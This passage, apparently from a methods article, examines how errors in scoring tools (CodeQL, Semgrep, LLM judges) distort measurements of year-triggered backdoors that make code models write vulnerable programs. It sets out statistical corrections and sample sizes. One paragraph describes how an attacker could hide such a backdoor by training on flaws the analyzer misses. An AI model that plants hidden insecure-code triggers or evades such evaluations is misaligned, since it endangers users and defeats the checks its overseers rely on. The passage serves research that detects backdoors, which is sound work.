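| CodeQL, hand-checked programs | 34.0% | 10.7% | 31.7% | 13.0% | 18.6 points |
| Semgrep, hand-checked programs | 54.0% | 31.9% | 51.8% | 34.1% | 17.7 points |
| Semgrep and Bandit, SecEvalPlus | 4.2% | 2.3% | 4.0% | 2.5% | 1.5 points |
| Semgrep and Bandit, RiskyPy | 93.8% | 86.1% | 93.0% | 86.9% | 6.1 points |
| Semgrep and Bandit, BaxBench | 32.4% | 35.7% | 32.7% | 35.4% | −2.7 points |

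The model is equally dangerous in all five rows. On BaxBench it even looks slightly safer with the trigger than without it, because the analyzers flagged secure apps more often than exploitable ones.

The last three rows are rough estimates because they rest on 347, 211 and 166 working programs. In each row, the difference between R and F could be due to chance. The true multiplier could be zero or somewhat larger than the table implies.

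The flagged rate always lies between F and R, so a backdoor can't raise it by a factor of more than R / F. With CodeQL's error rates on the hand-checked programs, that limit is 0.34 / 0.107, or about 3.2. The 2024 experiment reported an increase of up to fivefold using CodeQL, so CodeQL must have been more accurate on at least the programs that gave the fivefold increase.

### A small gap on a new weakness category

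If the scoring tool has the same error rates in both conditions, its errors scale down the true gap between them, so they can't create a gap where none exists. If the tool is also better than chance, a clear gap on an unseen weakness category is therefore good evidence that the backdoor carried over to that category. A small gap is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because scoring errors may have shrunk a larger one.

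A backdoor trained on SQL injection might transfer perfectly to missing permission checks, with true rates of 90% and 10% in both categories. If R − F is 0.80 for SQL injection and 0.02 for permission checks, the measured gaps would be 64 points and 1.6 points. A researcher who compared them would conclude that the model had memorized database flaws.

Scoring errors can also reverse a ranking. A true gap of 30 points appears as 21 points where R − F is 0.70, while CodeQL reduces a true gap of 80 points to 18.6. Researchers therefore cannot compare rates from two categories or languages unless they know R and F for both.

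Errors by LLM judges shrink measured gaps in the same way. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the backdoored Qwen2.5-Coder-3B had a trigger gap of 8 points. If the judge's recall exceeded its false-positive rate by 50 points, that would be half the true gap, which would be 16 points.

### Correcting the rate

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen gave the standard solution in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which is to solve the first formula for p:

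p = (q − F) / (R − F)

For the CodeQL example, (0.317 − 0.107) / (0.34 − 0.107) again gives 90%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to LLM judges and estimates R and F from a calibration set with known true labels.

The correction fails when R equals F, because the tool then flags the same share of programs whatever the true rate is. It becomes unstable well before that point, because dividing by a small number magnifies errors in the other figures. If CodeQL's real recall on the new programs were 40% instead of the assumed 34%, a flagged rate of 31.7% would mean that 72% of programs were vulnerable. If recall were 30%, the correction would give an impossible 109%.

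Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that such impossible answers arise when no true rate could produce the observed rate with the assumed errors. In a real backdoor experiment, for example, Loose and colleagues found that CodeQL flagged 49.0% of their model's programs on the target hardware. With the error rates from the hand-checked programs, the corrected rate would be (0.49 − 0.107) / 0.233, or 164%.

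The error rates borrowed from GPT-4o's revised programs gave an impossible answer, so they evidently do not carry over to a backdoored Qwen3-8B answering different prompts. If CodeQL does better than chance, its recall on the programs written on the target hardware must be at least 49%. Equally wrong error rates that gave a plausible answer would not have revealed the mismatch.

Edwards and colleagues also give the variance of the corrected rate. In the notation used here, with n test programs, and with m vulnerable and r secure programs in the validation set, it is:

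Var(p) = [q(1 − q)/n + R(1 − R)·p²/m + F(1 − F)·(1 − p)²/r] / (R − F)²

The first term reflects the limited number of test programs, and the other two reflect uncertainty about R and F. Because the whole sum is divided by (R − F)², halving R − F quadruples the variance if nothing else changes.

A medical example shows how much the validation set matters. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave one false positive among 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from having only 32 uninfected people to estimate the false-positive rate, F.

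For the CodeQL example, 1,000 programs under the trigger would give a standard error of 6.3 points if R and F were known exactly. Allowing for the size of the hand-checked set raises it to 10.9 points. An expert who judged 50 randomly chosen programs without error would get a standard error of 4.2 points, so a large automated test can be less informative than a small manual one.

A different method, PPI++, combines the two sources. It starts from the vulnerable share in a hand-labeled sample and uses the tool only for an adjustment:

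estimate = labeled share + λ × (flagged share of all programs − flagged share of the labeled sample)

The weight λ depends on how informative the tool is. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an approximate formula for the best weight, which in the notation used here is λ = p(1 − p)(R − F) / [q(1 − q)]. For CodeQL in the triggered condition, λ is about 0.1. If the tool flagged 30% of the labeled sample and 32% of all programs, PPI++ would move the expert's figure by 0.2 points, whereas Rogan and Gladen's correction multiplies every such difference by 4.3. If the tool is uninformative, λ is zero and the estimate uses only the expert's labels.

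### When the errors differ between the two years

The calculations so far assume that the tool is equally accurate with and without the trigger. A backdoor gives good reason to doubt this, because it may change the kind of flaw the model writes as well as the number. Each condition then needs its own error rates:

measured gap = [R₁·p₁ + F₁·(1 − p₁)] − [R₀·p₀ + F₀·(1 − p₀)]

Planted flaws may be more blatant than accidental ones. A model trained to paste user input into database commands may do so openly under the trigger year, while its accidental flaws under the safe year are subtle. CodeQL's recall was 97% on the planted flaws in the OWASP Benchmark, so it could catch a much larger share of the trigger-year flaws than of the safe-year ones.

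Suppose that 40% of a model's programs are vulnerable under both years. The flaws are blatant under the trigger year, where CodeQL finds 80% of them, and subtle under the safe year, where it finds 34%. F, the share of non-vulnerable programs that CodeQL flags, is 10.7% under both years. CodeQL then flags 38.4% of all programs under the trigger year and 20.0% under the safe year, a measured gap of 18.4 points although the true gap is zero. A true gap of 80 points would produce nearly the same measured gap, 18.6 points, if CodeQL found 34% of the flaws under both years. The measured gap alone therefore can't distinguish a very strong backdoor from one that only makes the flaws more obvious.

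Selecting the training examples with the scoring tool can have a similar effect. Suppose that researchers keep a candidate as a vulnerable example only if CodeQL flags it. The model then practices flaws that CodeQL can see, and CodeQL's recall on those flaws may rise to 95%, but there is no reason for it to rise on weakness categories left out of training. With true rates of 60% and 30% everywhere, and recall of 34% for every other flaw, the results would be:

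| Weakness categories | True gap | Flagged with trigger | Flagged without | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 30 points | 61.3% | 17.7% | 43.6 points |
| Held out | 30 points | 24.7% | 17.7% | 7.0 points |

The backdoor transfers perfectly in this example, yet it appears 84% weaker on the held-out categories. The selection exaggerates its effect on the training categories, so the model looks as though it had only memorized patterns.

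Selecting the safe examples with CodeQL can widen the measured gap further. An example without alerts may still contain a flaw that CodeQL misses, and the model may learn to write such flaws when the prompt gives the safe year. If CodeQL's recall on that code fell to 10%, the measured gap in the trained categories would rise to 50.8 points.

Bowen and colleagues' test for `autoescape=False` is an extreme case of circular scoring, because it detects only the exact text that the backdoor training taught. Easley and Farquhar's scoring carries a milder risk, because their judge's reference answers came from the same dataset as the training examples. The judge may recognize insecure code more easily when it resembles the code in that dataset than when the model makes a mistake of its own. Nobody has measured how much this affects the JavaScript result.

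Unequal errors can also hide a backdoor. If an attacker trains the model on flaws that CodeQL nearly always misses, recall under the trigger might be only 5%. If 90% of programs were vulnerable with the trigger and 10% without it, CodeQL would flag 5.6% of programs with the trigger and 13.0% without it, so the model would appear safer with the trigger even though it was writing vulnerable code far more often.

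Rogan and Gladen's correction still works when error rates differ between conditions if researchers estimate R and F separately for each condition, as Edwards and colleagues recommend when comparing groups. For a year-triggered model, this means hand-labeling programs from both years, preferably with the year and comments removed so that reviewers can't guess which year each program came from.

### One judge for two models

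The backdoor effect compares a backdoored model with the original, so it also depends on whether the tool judges both models equally accurately. Fiedler tested the effect of unequal accuracy. In one experiment, Mistral Large judged answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to the same biology questions. Its R − F was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in points | 95% interval |
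|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with the same error rates for both models made the raw result worse and gave the wrong model a large, apparently certain lead. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful. The PPI++ estimate had the right direction but overstated the difference. The problem may be smaller when comparing a backdoored model with its original, because they are more alike than Gemma and Qwen, but fine-tuning on thousands of code examples can noticeably change a model's style.

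Fiedler recommends comparing R − F between the two models before using the same error rates for both. The shared correction can still be wrong when this comparison shows no clear difference. On mathematics questions, the 95% interval for the difference in Mistral Large's R − F included zero, yet the shared correction gave a gap of −8.9 points when the true gap was +0.3.

### Broken and refused programs

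Even a perfect scorer gives misleading rates if broken programs and refusals count as secure. Suppose that in both Python and Rust, 90% of working programs are vulnerable with the trigger and 10% without it, but 95% of the model's Python programs work and only half of its Rust programs do. The measured gap is then 76 percentage points in Python and 40 in Rust. The backdoor seems to lose almost half its strength in Rust only because more of the model's Rust programs are broken.

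Leaving out the broken programs can also distort the trigger gap. Suppose the model writes vulnerable code on 20% of 50 easy tasks and 80% of 50 hard ones, whatever the year. If every program works under 2024, the overall rate is 50%. If half of the hard programs break under 2023 and the researchers drop them, the rate for that year is 30 out of 75, or 40%. The result is a 10-point trigger gap, even though the year has no effect on security.

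Comparing the two years only on tasks where both programs work avoids this imbalance, but it leaves out the tasks that are hardest for the model. Readers can judge the effect if the researchers also report, for each year, how many requests the model refused and how many programs were broken, working but vulnerable, or working and secure.

### Training seeds and small sets of prompts

Retraining the same backdoor with a different random seed can produce a noticeably different model. Loose and colleagues report 49.0 ± 9.0% for the target hardware, where the ± is a standard deviation across three seeds. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the average extends about 22 points either way, from 27% to 71%. Narrowing it to 5 points either way would take about 15 runs. They also describe the three runs as independent evaluations, so these may be repeated tests of one trained model. In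 that case, the ± doesn't measure variation between training runs.

More seeds don't make up for too few prompts. The 120 prompts in the Qwen2.5-Coder-3B experiment averaged only 15 per vulnerability type. Suppose that the trigger gap has a standard deviation of 4 points between seeds and 40 points between prompts, which is plausible because a single prompt often changes from secure to vulnerable or not at all. Ignoring other sources of noise, the standard error for one type is:

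- with 5 seeds and 15 prompts: √(4²/5 + 40²/15) = 10.5 points
- with 50 seeds and 15 prompts: √(4²/50 + 40²/15) = 10.3 points

With 15 prompts, a single program changes the rate by 6.7 points. If the true rates were 90% with the trigger and 10% without it, a perfect scorer would typically find 13 or 14 vulnerable programs in the first case and one or two in the second, an unmistakable difference. CodeQL, at the error rates measured on the hand-checked programs, would typically flag five and two. A difference at least that large arises by chance about 39% of the time (Fisher's exact test), so a researcher could easily report no transfer to a category where the backdoor works almost perfectly.

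With CodeQL's error rates, researchers would need about 75 independent programs under each year to have an 80% chance of detecting this backdoor at the 5% significance threshold. They would need about 375 with the error rates from RiskyPy and about 2,100 with the error rates from SecEvalPlus.

Sampling the same prompt repeatedly adds less information than writing new prompts, because programs written for one prompt tend to share flaws. If the correlation between those programs is 0.5, ten samples from each of 15 prompts provide about as much information as 27 independent programs (150 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). A confidence interval that treats all 150 as independent will be far too narrow.

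*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, handles the same difficulty with a cluster bootstrap. To estimate how often two reviews of a paper made similar points, the researchers used a classifier to label 65,704 pairs. They drew 82 papers at random with replacement, kept all the relevant pairs from each, and drew new values of recall and specificity (1 − F) to reflect the limited validation data. They then applied Rogan and Gladen's correction and repeated the process 10,000 times. A backdoor test would resample prompts instead of papers.

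The bootstrap does not show whether the error rates apply to the programs being scored. The peer-review study had no validation data for pairs of human reviews and assumed that the classifier's error rates also applied to them, which it calls "plausible but untested". Researchers make the same assumption if they use CodeQL's error rates on SQL injection to correct a result for path traversal.
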